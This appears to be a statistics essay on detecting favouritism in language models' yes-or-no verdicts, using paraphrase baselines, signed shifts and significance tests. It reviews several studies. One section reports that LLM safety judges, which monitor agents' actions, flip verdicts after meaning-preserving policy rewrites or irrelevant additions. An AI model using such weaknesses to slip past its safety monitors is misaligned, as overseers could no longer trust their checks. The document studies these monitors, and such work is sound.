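Yang and colleagues first tried the comparison on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender should not matter and swapped every gendered term. For the baseline, GPT-5.2 reworded one randomly chosen sentence in each question, changing about the same share of tokens as the swap. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose answers differ, whatever the direction, and the excess flip rate is the swap's flip rate minus the baseline's.

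| Model | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, paraphrase | Excess | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points | .272 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points | .038 |

Only the larger model shows a detectable effect of gender when flip rates are compared with the baseline, and that effect is small. Flip rates alone make the smaller model look twice as sensitive to gender as the larger one. The paper's abstract gives figures only for the smaller model, which makes wording seem to explain the effect of gender more fully than it did.

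Their second experiment revisited MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions that Gourabathina and colleagues had used to argue that a patient's gender and writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to visit a clinic, and whether to order tests or a referral. Each edit swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant phrases or added colourful language. Comparing the edits with the paraphrase baseline on five measures of change gave 120 tests, of which five were significant after correction for multiple testing.

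The five measures describe the same answers, so the 120 tests amount to 24 separate comparisons. All five significant results come from two of these, in which colourful language affected the smaller model's answers about home care and clinic visits. Its flip rate for home care was 17 points above the paraphrase baseline. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model. But with only 100 patients and a strict threshold (p below about .004), the tests could easily have missed a modest effect. The smaller model also answered "yes" to 99% of the questions about tests and referrals, which left little room for flips.

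Yang and colleagues then compared the same edits with reruns of the unedited prompts, using 10 runs of each. The table shows the number of questions, out of three, on which each edit changed the answers significantly more than rerunning the unedited prompt did.

| Edit | More than reruns, 8B | More than reruns, 70B | More than paraphrases, 8B | More than paraphrases, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
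| Gender removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hesitant phrases added | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Colourful language added | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Fourteen of the 24 comparisons exceeded sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. A tester who compared only against reruns would have reported that the larger model responds to gender on two questions out of three. The two counts are not fully comparable, because the baselines required different statistics and the paraphrase test is structurally more demanding. Yang and colleagues do not estimate how many of the 12 failures are due to that difference.

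The same pattern appeared in DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people of different races, genders and ages. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of answering "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to move a probability of 50% to 73%. Yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons in either model exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The tests may have missed a consistent effect, because they measured how much the answers changed and ignored the direction. If changing the person's race moved every decision towards "yes", and paraphrasing moved decisions by the same amount but half towards "yes" and half towards "no", these tests would find no difference.

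### Building the baseline

The baseline edit should change about as much text as the edit being tested. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the MedPerturb descriptions at five levels, changing from 5% to 60% of the tokens. Over that range, the smaller Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% for home care and from 5% to 13% for clinic visits. A gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens would therefore seem harmless if it were compared with a paraphrase that changes 20%.

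A baseline that is too short causes the opposite error, making the excess look too large. In place of paraphrasing, the researchers began each description with one irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. Against this baseline, colourful language produced 26 points of excess flips for home care in the smaller model and 10 in the larger one. Against paraphrases of similar length, the excess was 17 and 2 points.

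To match the lengths, Yang and colleagues calculated the share of tokens that each edit changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase within half a percentage point of it. The model had up to 50 attempts, with feedback after each, and if all of them missed, the researchers generally used the closest one that did not exceed the target. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed one token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense". Paraphrases hit the target for 98% of the gender edits. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22% did, and every miss was too short. This made the baseline for colourful language slightly too lenient, although half of those paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target length.

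Each edit of each description had only one paraphrase. That is enough for an average over many cases, but judging a particular case takes several, because any single paraphrase may be unusual. In the bus example with five wordings, comparing the 55% wording with the 50% wording would suggest that the model barely reacts to rewording, while comparing it with the 40% wording would suggest that it reacts substantially.

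For a mirrored pair, the tester can write each wording twice, once with each assignment of the parties. Comparing the two assignments within one wording shows how often exchanging the parties flips the verdict, and comparing two wordings with the same assignment gives the baseline flip rate. If exchanging the parties changes six tokens, the two wordings should also differ by about six.

People should then check that each paraphrase preserves the meaning. Srikanth and colleagues set three conditions for an acceptable paraphrase: the correct answer stays the same, the new text does not contradict the rest of the problem, and it still fits the situation described. One of their problems concerns whether it is okay to cancel a job interview, given that "you are too lazy to get out of bed". They accepted a version in which the person lacks the motivation to leave a comfortable bed, and rejected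 one in which the person feels sick and cannot get up. Illness, unlike laziness, is an excuse for staying in bed. For moral cases, reviewers should look especially for changes in intention, certainty, force and blame. A strict reviewer might reject "shove" as a paraphrase of "push" because it suggests more violence.

The tester can also check the procedure with one edit that must change the answer and one that should not. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, 84 and 96 points above the baseline. They then made the patient one year older and asked the same question. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant change and the fifth was borderline (p = .046), while the larger model showed little effect. The gender question shows only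 that the method can detect a very large effect. Their experiment on occupations, described in the next section, is better evidence of the method's sensitivity because it detected a much smaller effect.

### When a paraphrase alters the meaning

Some of the flips in the baseline may be reasonable responses to a change of meaning, since no two wordings mean exactly the same thing. Yang and colleagues concede that even a small change to a medical description can affect its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. They argue that such flips make their test conservative, because a higher baseline is harder to exceed.

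Careless paraphrases that change a question's meaning can hide favouritism. Suppose truly equivalent wordings flip 6% of verdicts and exchanging the parties flips 9%, an excess of three percentage points. If careless paraphrases raise the baseline to 9%, the excess disappears. A tester looking for favouritism may then miss a real effect but is less likely to report a false one. The same error helps a developer who wants to show that its model is even-handed, because it makes a biased model look fair. Yang and colleagues accordingly read their negative results as a failure to distinguish the effect of changing gender or race from that of paraphrasing, which need not mean that gender or race has no effect.

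### A randomization test that cannot succeed

A study can include harmless edits without properly comparing them with the edit under test. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) present ICE-GUARD, a method for finding decisions that depend on irrelevant features. They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, such as hiring and finance, and swapped names, credentials or positive and negative phrasing. Across 11 models, the average flip rate was 2.2% for names and other demographic details, 5.8% for credentials and 5.0% for phrasing. Some of these flips may be reasonable, because the source of a recommendation is some evidence of its quality. One finance case, for example, changes the source from a bank's top analyst to a retail investor's blog.

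Basu and Chakraborty estimate a noise rate of about 5% from 300 control pairs that differ only in punctuation or a single synonym, and they apply it to every model and field. That rate is almost certainly too high for GLM-5, which had an overall flip rate of 1.1% even when the swaps were meant to reveal bias. It may be too low for finance, where credential swaps flipped 22.6% of decisions. If many of the finance cases are close calls between "buy" and "hold", punctuation and synonym edits would also flip more of them than usual.

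The method's second check compares each swap with 20 random word substitutions of the same length. Let dᵢ be 1 if the swap flips case i and 0 otherwise, and let c̄ᵢ be the share of the 20 random edits that flip it. The win rate is the share of cases in which dᵢ > c̄ᵢ. Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate above 55% as confirmation of a systematic effect.

When the swap does not flip a case, dᵢ is 0 and cannot exceed c̄ᵢ, so the win rate cannot be higher than the flip rate. In the version of the paper dated 20 March 2026, the highest flip rate for any field and type of swap, pooled over the models, is 22.6%, for credentials in finance. The win rate therefore cannot reach the 55% threshold, or the 50% threshold that an appendix uses instead. The paper reports no win rates, so the error does not distort its published flip rates, but it leaves them without the check described in the method.

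The formula can also produce false alarms. When a swap flips a case, it counts as a win unless all 20 random edits flip the case too, so the win rate is nearly the same as the flip rate whatever the random edits do. Consider two sets of 100 cases:

| | Cases flipped by the swap | Share of random edits that flip each case | Win rate | Average of dᵢ − c̄ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap has a real effect | 20 | 0% | 20%, fails | 0.20 |
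| Swap is no worse than random edits | 60 | 60% | 60%, passes | 0 |

The average difference in the last column gives the right answer in both sets. To test it, the analyst can pick one of the 21 edits of each case at random, treat it as the swap, and recalculate the average. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The control edits should be paraphrases checked by reviewers, because a random word substitution can change the facts of a case and justify a different verdict.

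## Direction: how a one-sided shift differs from a high rate of change

The flip rate doesn't measure which side gained from each change of verdict. A model that permits the bus push only when it saves the trade unionists has the same flip rate as one that permits it only when it saves the managers. A test for favouritism has to count these two outcomes separately.

Suppose the tester runs version A, which benefits the preferred side, and version B once each in separate conversations. The runs are independent, so the probability of any pair of verdicts is the product of their individual probabilities.

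| | Version B: permitted | Version B: not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: permitted | pA × pB | pA × (1 − pB) |
| Version A: not permitted | (1 − pA) × pB | (1 − pA) × (1 − pB) |

The top-right and bottom-left cells contain the discordant pairs, in which the model permits the act in one version and forbids it in the other. Top-right pairs favour the preferred side, and bottom-left pairs favour the other side. The flip rate is the sum of the two cells. Their difference is

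pA(1 − pB) − pB(1 − pA) = pA − pB,

which is the signed shift.

If the model ignores who benefits, pA and pB have the same value p, and both discordant cells have probability p(1 − p). Independent sampling noise therefore produces the two kinds of discordant pair equally often in the long run, however noisy the model is. In a finite test the two counts will still differ somewhat by chance, and the next section covers tests that allow for this.

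### Why subtracting the noise leaves a square

Noise cancels out of the signed shift but inflates the flip rate, so a tester who uses the flip rate has to subtract a baseline. For a mirrored pair, as for two wordings of one case, subtracting the average self-disagreement rate leaves the square of the gap in verdict probability:

(pA + pB − 2pA·pB) − (pA + pB − pA² − pB²) = (pA − pB)².

The first bracket is the flip rate, and the second is the average of the two self-disagreement rates, 2pA(1 − pA) and 2pB(1 − pB).

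Suppose a model permits the push 95% of the time when it saves the trade unionists and 85% of the time when it saves the managers. When each version is run once, the verdicts favour the trade unionists in 14.25% of pairs (0.95 × 0.15) and the managers in 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85), so the flip rate is 18.5%. The self-disagreement rates are 9.5% and 25.5%, which average 17.5%. The excess flip rate is only one percentage point, although the signed shift is 10 points. Yang and colleagues use the same two probabilities to show how flip rates can miss a real change. If the tester records only the more likely verdict for each version, both are recorded as "permitted" and the flip rate is zero.

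The raw flip rate also depends on how close the model is to an even split:

| pA and pB | Flip rate | Average self-disagreement | Excess | Signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 18.5% | 17.5% | 1 point | +10 points |
| 55% and 45% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 point | +10 points |
| 10% and 0% | 10% | 9% | 1 point | +10 points |
| 85% and 95% | 18.5% | 17.5% | 1 point | −10 points |

The same 10-point tilt produces flip rates from 10% to 50.5%. Subtracting the baseline removes that variation, but the excess depends on the square of the tilt, so it is the same whether the model favours the trade unionists or the managers.

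The observed difference between two shares of "permitted" answers is correct on average, but its square is too large on average because sampling noise adds its own variance. With 10 runs of each version and a true probability of 50% for both, the average squared difference is 0.05, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points even though the true gap is zero. Oesterheld, who compares models' ratings of philosophical arguments before and after rewording, corrects for this by subtracting (Var X + Var Y)/n from the squared difference, where X and Y are the responses to the two versions and n is the number of runs of each.

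With one yes-or-no run per version, the squared difference is 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they agree, so its average is the flip rate. The sum of the variances, pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB), is the average self-disagreement rate. The identity above is therefore Oesterheld's correction for n = 1, although the tester still needs reruns to estimate the variances. He notes that the corrected estimate can fall below zero, even though the quantity it estimates is never negative, so a slightly negative excess flip rate is normal when the true shift is near zero.

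### A directional effect with almost no flips

Yang and colleagues, whose paraphrase baseline accounted for most of the medical effects in the previous section, also tested a bias they expected to find. They gave two Qwen3 models biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and asked which job each person held. They recorded the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse", which is the logit of "professor" minus the logit of "nurse". They then swapped the gendered terms, so that the biographies described the men as women and the women as men.

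Their hypothesis, based on well-documented stereotypes, was that changing a person to female would lower the log-odds of "professor". They estimated the effect with the regression

change in log-odds = β × direction + error,

where direction is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. They measured each change against a paraphrase that altered about as many tokens. If editing a biography in itself pushed the answer towards "professor", that push would cancel out of β, because half the swaps ran in each direction.

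| Model | Biographies | β | Flips in excess of paraphrasing | p for the excess flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4,472 | −0.49 | 0.7 points | < .001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,472 | −0.52 | 0.6 points | < .001 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,724 | −0.47 | 0.8 points | .001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,724 | −0.55 | 0.3 points | .093 |

The shift was in the predicted direction and about half a unit in every row, with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. The excess flip rate was always under one point, and in the smaller sample it was not statistically significant for the 8B model. A tester who looked only at flips could have concluded that this model was unbiased.

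Flips were rare because, for most biographies, one answer was much more likely than the other. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20 across biographies. If they followed a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 17.5, a shift of half a unit would move only about 1% of them across zero and change which answer was more likely.

By the same figures, the bias had little practical effect on this task. At log-odds of 15, the probability of "professor" is above 99.9999% both before and after the shift, so users would get the same answer. At even odds, the same shift would lower the probability from 50% to 38%. A shift in log-odds matters most when the probability is near 50%, as it may be on contested moral cases. The tester should therefore also report the shift in verdict probability, since that is what users experience.

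### Shifts that cancel across cases

A test normally covers many mirrored pairs, and the model may favour different sides in different pairs. Let δᵢ be the signed shift for case i, averaged over wordings. The paraphrase baseline is the flip rate between two randomly chosen wordings with the parties in the same roles, averaged over versions A and B. If the tester also compares version A in one wording with version B in another, the earlier algebra applies to the averaged probabilities, and case i has an excess of δᵢ². The average of a set of squares equals the square of their mean plus their variance, so over all cases

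excess flip rate = (mean of δᵢ)² + variance of δᵢ.

This equation holds only if the two versions are worded differently. The model in the earlier example permits pushing 80% of the time and shoving 20% of the time, whoever benefits. If versions A and B use the same verb, their verdicts differ in 32% of pairs. The paraphrase baseline, which compares the two verbs, is 68%, so the excess is −36 points even though exchanging the parties has no effect. If version A uses one verb and version B uses the other, their verdicts differ in 68% of pairs, and the excess is correctly zero. The signed shift does not have this problem, so the tester can calculate it within each wording and then average the results.

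The equation shows how models with the same flip rate can behave very differently. The outputs of the three models below depend only on the parties and on chance, so each model's rerun baseline equals its paraphrase baseline.

| Model | pA and pB | Flip rate | Baseline | Excess | Mean signed shift | Expected discordant pairs per 100, for and against the preferred side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
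| Noisy | 50% and 50% in every case | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 25 and 25 |
| Quirky | 90% and 50% in half the cases, 50% and 90% in the rest | 50% | 34% | 16 points | 0 | 25 and 25 |
| Leaning | 90% and 50% in every case | 50% | 34% | 16 points | +40 points | 45 and 5 |

The quirky model might favour trade unionists in cases about workplace safety and managers in cases about pay. With one run per version, its discordant pairs look the same as the noisy model's. Reruns can distinguish the two, because the quirky model's verdicts on each version are more stable than its flip rate would suggest. But the quirky and leaning models have the same excess flip rate, and only the mean signed shift distinguishes them.

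Most real models will probably combine these patterns. If a model favours trade unionists by 40 points in 70% of cases and managers by 40 points in the other 30%, its mean shift is 16 points. The excess is still 16 points, but only 2.6 come from the squared mean and 13.4 from variation between cases. An excess of 16 points is compatible with any mean shift from −40 to +40, so we can infer very little about favouritism from the excess alone.

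In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found many shifts that nearly cancel. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before questions from four benchmarks and tested eight models. Each model answered each question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them, using ten different sets of pseudo-words. The researchers reported both the mean change in the probability of a correct answer, in which gains and losses cancel, and the average absolute change, in which they add up.

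Noise inflates an absolute change just as it inflates a flip rate. A model with a 50% chance of being right in both conditions would show an average absolute change of about 12.5 points with 20 runs per condition. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew both groups of answers from the runs without pseudo-words, then subtracted the average result. The table gives some of their results on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts.

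| Model | Benchmark | Mean change | Average absolute change, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | MMLU-Pro | +0.1 points | 5.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MMLU-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA | +0.6 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SimpleQA | −5.9 | 6.9 |

Grok's gains and losses almost cancelled out on MMLU-Pro, while Gemini mostly improved on GPQA. DeepSeek's changes cancelled out on MMLU-Pro but were nearly all losses on SimpleQA, so a model can show no directional shift on one set of cases and a clear one on another. The correction for noise is approximate. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the corrected absolute change (1.2 points) is smaller than the mean change (2.1 points), which is impossible for the true values. Either the correction removed too much or part of the mean change was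 noise.

In GPT-5.4, different kinds of irrelevant text, including random web pages, tended to shift answers to the same MMLU-Pro questions in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.37. This suggests that some of the shifts are stable. They were also specific to each model, since the correlation between models averaged zero. Answers tended to shift further on questions where a model was less certain (a rank correlation of 0.21), but uncertainty hardly predicted the direction. These results show that cancelling shifts occur in language models, but they come from factual questions with right and wrong answers, so they don't show how common such shifts are in moral verdicts.

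*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) found a similar contrast between two kinds of edit in a test of models that locate items on a computer screen. A style change flipped 14.9% of predictions, making 378 worse and 320 better, and the net effect was not distinguishable from zero. The other edit, which the study calls a precision perturbation, flipped a similar share, 15.5%, but systematically reduced accuracy.

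### Whether an inconsistent model can be biased

Some researchers have argued that unstable answers count against a charge of bias. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), an article from the university's AI institute, the computer scientist Jared Moore says that nobody can really call a model biased if its answers change when a question is rephrased or translated. He reasons that a biased person would act somewhat similarly in a variety of circumstances. His argument can be set out in four steps:

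1. To be biased is to have a tendency that appears in a variety of circumstances.
2. A model whose answers change with the wording or language of a question has no such tendency.
3. Models' answers to controversial questions do change in this way.
4. Therefore, models are not biased on controversial questions.

Moore's team asked several models 8,000 questions on 300 topics, including paraphrases, related questions and translations into three languages. The large models were fairly consistent overall, and sometimes more consistent than people, but their answers varied more on topics such as euthanasia. These results give the third step some support, although the article does not report how much of the variation was sampling noise.

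Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) used a more cautious version of this argument in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. They reasoned that if a model's answers to a moral questionnaire vary greatly with the prompt, a consistent bias is unlikely to be distorting its behaviour on other tasks. They put 50 random dialogues from books before the questionnaire, which scores how much weight a person gives to five moral concerns. GPT-3's scores for fairness and loyalty to one's group varied little, while its scores for harm and authority varied more. Google's PaLM was more consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's stable scores that it might carry a moral bias into other tasks.

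The first step of Moore's argument is a reasonable definition of bias, but the second does not follow from it. A model's answers can vary widely while the difference between its treatment of two parties stays the same. Suppose five wordings of the bus case produce these verdict probabilities:

| Wording | Trade unionists saved (pA) | Managers saved (pB) | Signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | +15 points |
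| 2 | 45% | 30% | +15 |
| 3 | 65% | 50% | +15 |
| 4 | 85% | 70% | +15 |
| 5 | 95% | 80% | +15 |

This model favours the trade unionists by 15 points in every wording, which is the kind of tendency the first step requires. Yet by Moore's test it is too inconsistent to be biased, because rewording the question can move its verdict probability by 70 points. Variation in the verdicts cannot rule out a general lean. To do that, a tester would have to show that the signed shift is close to zero on average, for instance because the model favours trade unionists in some wordings and managers in others.

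Moore's evidence bears more directly on whether a model holds a settled position. A model that supports euthanasia in half of all wordings and opposes it in the other half has no settled view, but it could still approve euthanasia more readily for one group of patients than for another. Inconsistency also makes such a bias harder to detect, because a noisier model needs more runs, so a small test may miss a real bias.

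### Safety judges that are both unstable and directional

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found both unstable verdicts and a one-sided response in the same AI safety judges. A safety judge is a language model that reads a record of an AI agent's actions and a written policy, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". The experiment kept the records fixed and changed the policy.

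The researchers made equivalent rewrites by altering sentence structure, substituting words of the same force, or moving exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning on six points, including its scope and the level of risk it allowed. For a change that should matter, the researchers wrote strict and lenient policies about the same risks. For example, a strict policy might prohibit "any violation", while the lenient one prohibits only "clear and significant violations". Each judge applied both policies to 200 records.

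| Judge | Unsafe to safe under the lenient policy | Safe to unsafe under the lenient policy | Flip rate, strict to lenient | Excess flips, equivalent rewrites | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 141 | 0 | 70.5% | 3.5 points | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 122 | 1 | 61.5% | 1.1 | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 0 | 59.0% | −0.8 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 0 | 35.0% | 7.6 | 1.1% |
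| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 0 | 32.0% | 3.6 | 0.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini gave different verdicts in 6.8% of pairs of runs, even at temperature zero. If the lenient policy had made no difference, that noise would have produced about seven changes in each direction. Instead, 122 verdicts changed from unsafe to safe and one changed the other way. The second step of Moore's argument therefore fails in practice too, since a model with unstable verdicts can still respond to a change almost entirely in one direction. A more lenient policy should clear more conduct, so this response is not a fault in the judges.

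Some equivalent rewrites of the policy also changed verdicts. According to the abstract, they flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts above the self-disagreement rate, with that maximum coming from DeepSeek when exceptions were moved to the front. However, the detailed results include a higher figure of 10.4 points, for Gemini after changes to sentence structure. In one case, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. A judge called the refusal unsafe in every run with the original policy, but safe after an irrelevant exception was moved to the front.

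Weng and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. Even for Gemini, the judge most affected by equivalent rewrites overall, the change from strict to lenient flipped more than four times as many verdicts as the rewrites did above its self-disagreement rate.

The excess figures are also less certain than they appear, because the researchers measured self-disagreement only with the original policy, while the identity requires the average for both versions. Suppose a judge answers "safe" 50% of the time under the original policy and 90% of the time under a rewrite. Its flip rate and its self-disagreement under the original policy are both 50%, so this method gives an excess of zero, although the correct figure is 16 points. If the probabilities were swapped, the method would give 32 points. GPT-5.6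 Sol's result of −0.8 points is therefore weak evidence that rewording had no effect.

A one-sided change does not prove that the model responded to anything relevant. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and notes about review committees to the policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. The additions had no bearing on whether the agent had behaved safely. The researchers suggest that the judges treated them as signs of a stricter policy.

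## Statistical tests of whether switches favour one side

The two counts of discordant pairs can differ by chance alone, so testers need to know how often chance would produce an imbalance at least as large as the one they found. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as evidence against chance.

The null hypothesis is the claim that the tester tries to reject. Here it is

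H₀: the mean of δᵢ is 0,

where δᵢ is the signed shift for case i, averaged over wordings. H₀ puts no limit on noise. The previous section's noisy model satisfies it, and so does the quirky model, whose 40-point leans in opposite directions cancel out across cases.

The tester also has to decide which cases the mean covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. A claim that a model favours trade unionists is normally about the wider population of similar cases, so the tests below treat the cases as a sample from it.

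### One run per version: the McNemar test

The exact McNemar test, which is a sign test on the discordant pairs, needs only one run of each version. Let b be the number of discordant pairs that favour the preferred side, c the number that favour the other side, and n = b + c. Under H₀, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, so the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,min(b,c))] / 2ⁿ,

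where C(n,x) is the number of ways to choose x pairs from n. If b = c, p is 1.

Suppose 18 of 60 mirrored pairs are discordant, 14 in favour of the trade unionists and 4 in favour of the managers. Then p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060)/262,144 = 0.031. If one of the 14 had gone the other way, the split would be 13 to 5 and p would be 0.096.

The other 42 pairs do not enter the calculation, so a split of 14 to 4 would give the same p-value in a test of 1,000 pairs. The estimated signed shift, (b − c) divided by the number of pairs, would fall from 17 percentage points to 1. Testers should therefore report the shift as well as the p-value.

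The exact test produces fewer false positives than its 5% threshold allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, and the rate never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed, C(n,b)/2ⁿ, from the two-sided p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the same scenarios, and it detected real differences more often than the exact test. For the split of 14 to 4, the mid-p value is 0.019. In one medical study they reanalysed, a split of 7 to 1 gave 0.070 by the exact test and 0.039 by the mid-p test, so the result was significant at the 5% level only by the mid-p test. Because the choice of version can change the result, testers should make it before they see the data.

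### Why reruns are not extra cases

The McNemar test assumes that the pairs are independent. Rerunning each case many times and counting every pair of runs violates this assumption.

Suppose the tester writes ten cases and runs each version 20 times on the quirky model. By chance, seven of the ten cases lean towards trade unionists. Pairing the runs gives 200 pairs, of which about 66 favour trade unionists and 34 favour managers. The McNemar test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.002. But a model equally likely to lean either way in each case will produce a split of seven to three or wider 34% of the time.

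The small p-value supports the narrower claim that the model's mean shift on these ten cases is 16 points towards trade unionists. More reruns would confirm this figure but would not show what the model does in other cases.

Miller (2024) gives the same warning about benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error from the differences between questions. When several questions concern the same passage of text, he uses clustered standard errors, which allow for the correlation between them. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 points he got by treating the questions as independent.

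Paraphrases of the same question should not be counted as independent observations either. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests whether retraining has changed a model's behaviour by asking each question in six wordings, and counts each question as one independent unit. In a mirrored test, the unit is the case, including all its wordings and reruns. If a tester writes ten cases from one template, changing only the vehicle in the bus example, those ten cases should count as one unit.

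### Many runs per version: the sign-flip test

With many runs, the tester can estimate each case's shift, dᵢ, as the share of "permitted" answers in version A minus the share in version B. If exchanging the parties has no effect and both versions have the same number of runs, a shift of +20 points is exactly as likely as a shift of −20. *Permutation tests for experimental data* (2023) describes a test built on this symmetry, which is often attributed to the statistician R. A. Fisher:

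1. Calculate the mean of the observed shifts.
2. List every way of assigning plus and minus signs to them. With m cases there are 2ᵐ ways.
3. Calculate the mean shift for each assignment.
4. Count the assignments whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean, and divide by 2ᵐ. The result is the two-sided p-value.

Suppose eight cases have shifts of +40, +30, +25, +20, +15, +10, +5 and −5 points, with a mean of 17.5. In the sign-flip test, only 6 of the 256 possible sign assignments give a mean at least this far from zero, so p = 0.023. A sign test, which uses only the directions (seven positive and one negative), gives p = 0.070. The sign-flip test gives a lower p-value because the only shift towards managers is one of the smallest.

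When all five cases lean towards trade unionists, only two of the 32 possible sign assignments, all plus and all minus, are as extreme as the observed one. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, however many times the tester runs each version. With six cases, the minimum falls to 0.031. A one-sided test for a tilt towards the trade unionists, if chosen in advance, could reach 0.031 with five cases, but it could not detect a tilt towards the managers.

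*Low-cost fine-tuning of SmolVLA with smoothness regularization and chunk-aware auxiliary supervision* (2026), a study of robot control, follows this rule. Its researchers ran 50 trials on each of ten tasks, then applied a sign-flip test to ten differences between success rates, with 1,024 sign assignments, instead of treating the 500 trials as independent.

The sign-flip test needs independent cases too. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (2026) found that related differences produce too many false positives. If several cases come from one template, the tester should reverse their signs together.

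The test also assumes that the shifts are symmetric around zero, which is a stronger condition than a mean of zero. Suppose a model leans 5 points towards managers in 90% of cases and 45 points towards trade unionists in the other 10%. Its mean shift is zero, so H₀ is true. But 12% of samples of 20 cases will contain none of the large shifts. With enough runs to measure each shift accurately, all 20 cases in such a sample will lean towards managers, and the test will wrongly indicate a tilt, with a p-value of about 0.000002. Other tests on the same 20 cases would too. A larger sample of cases reduces this risk, but more runs of the same cases do not.

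### Separating the sources: mixed-effects logistic regression

A tester with several wordings and many runs can estimate tilt, quirks and paraphrase sensitivity together. A mixed-effects logistic regression combines fixed effects, which are the same for every case, with random effects, which vary from case to case. For case i in wording j, it can take the form

log-odds of "permitted" = β₀ + β₁s + uᵢ + vᵢs + wᵢⱼ,

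where s is +½ for version A and −½ for version B. The random effects uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢⱼ each have a mean of zero and usually follow a normal distribution.

| Part of the model | What it measures |
|---|---|
| β₁, the coefficient for side | Direction: the average tilt towards the preferred side |
| Variance of uᵢ | How much cases differ in how readily the model permits the act |
| Variance of vᵢ, the case-by-side term | Stable quirks: how much the tilt differs between cases |
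| Variance of wᵢⱼ | Paraphrase sensitivity |
| No separate term | Sampling noise: each verdict is a random draw with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p) |

To test for favouritism, we check whether β₁ differs from zero. The quirky and leaning models both moved between 50% and 90%, a difference of 2.2 in log-odds. The leaning model has β₁ = 2.2 and no variation in vᵢ, while the quirky model has β₁ = 0 and a standard deviation of 2.2 in vᵢ. For the noisy model, both β₁ and the standard deviation of vᵢ are zero. If favouritism is stronger under some wordings than others, the regression also needs a wording-by-side term.

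Leaving out vᵢ would repeat the mistake of counting reruns as cases, because the regression would treat differences in tilt between cases as sampling noise. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well AI systems grade short answers, ran into a similar problem, where simpler models that let only the baseline vary could give overly optimistic or unstable conclusions about the fixed effects.

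β₁ measures the average shift in log-odds, which can differ from the average shift in probability. Suppose half the cases are close calls, where the model permits the act 62% of the time for trade unionists and 38% for managers. In the other half it nearly always permits the act, 97.1% of the time for trade unionists and 98.9% for managers. The log-odds shifts are +1 and −1, so they average zero, but the mean signed shift is +11 points. After fitting the regression, the tester should calculate the predicted probability for each version and report the difference. Allowing uᵢ and vᵢ to correlate lets the regression represent this kind of pattern.

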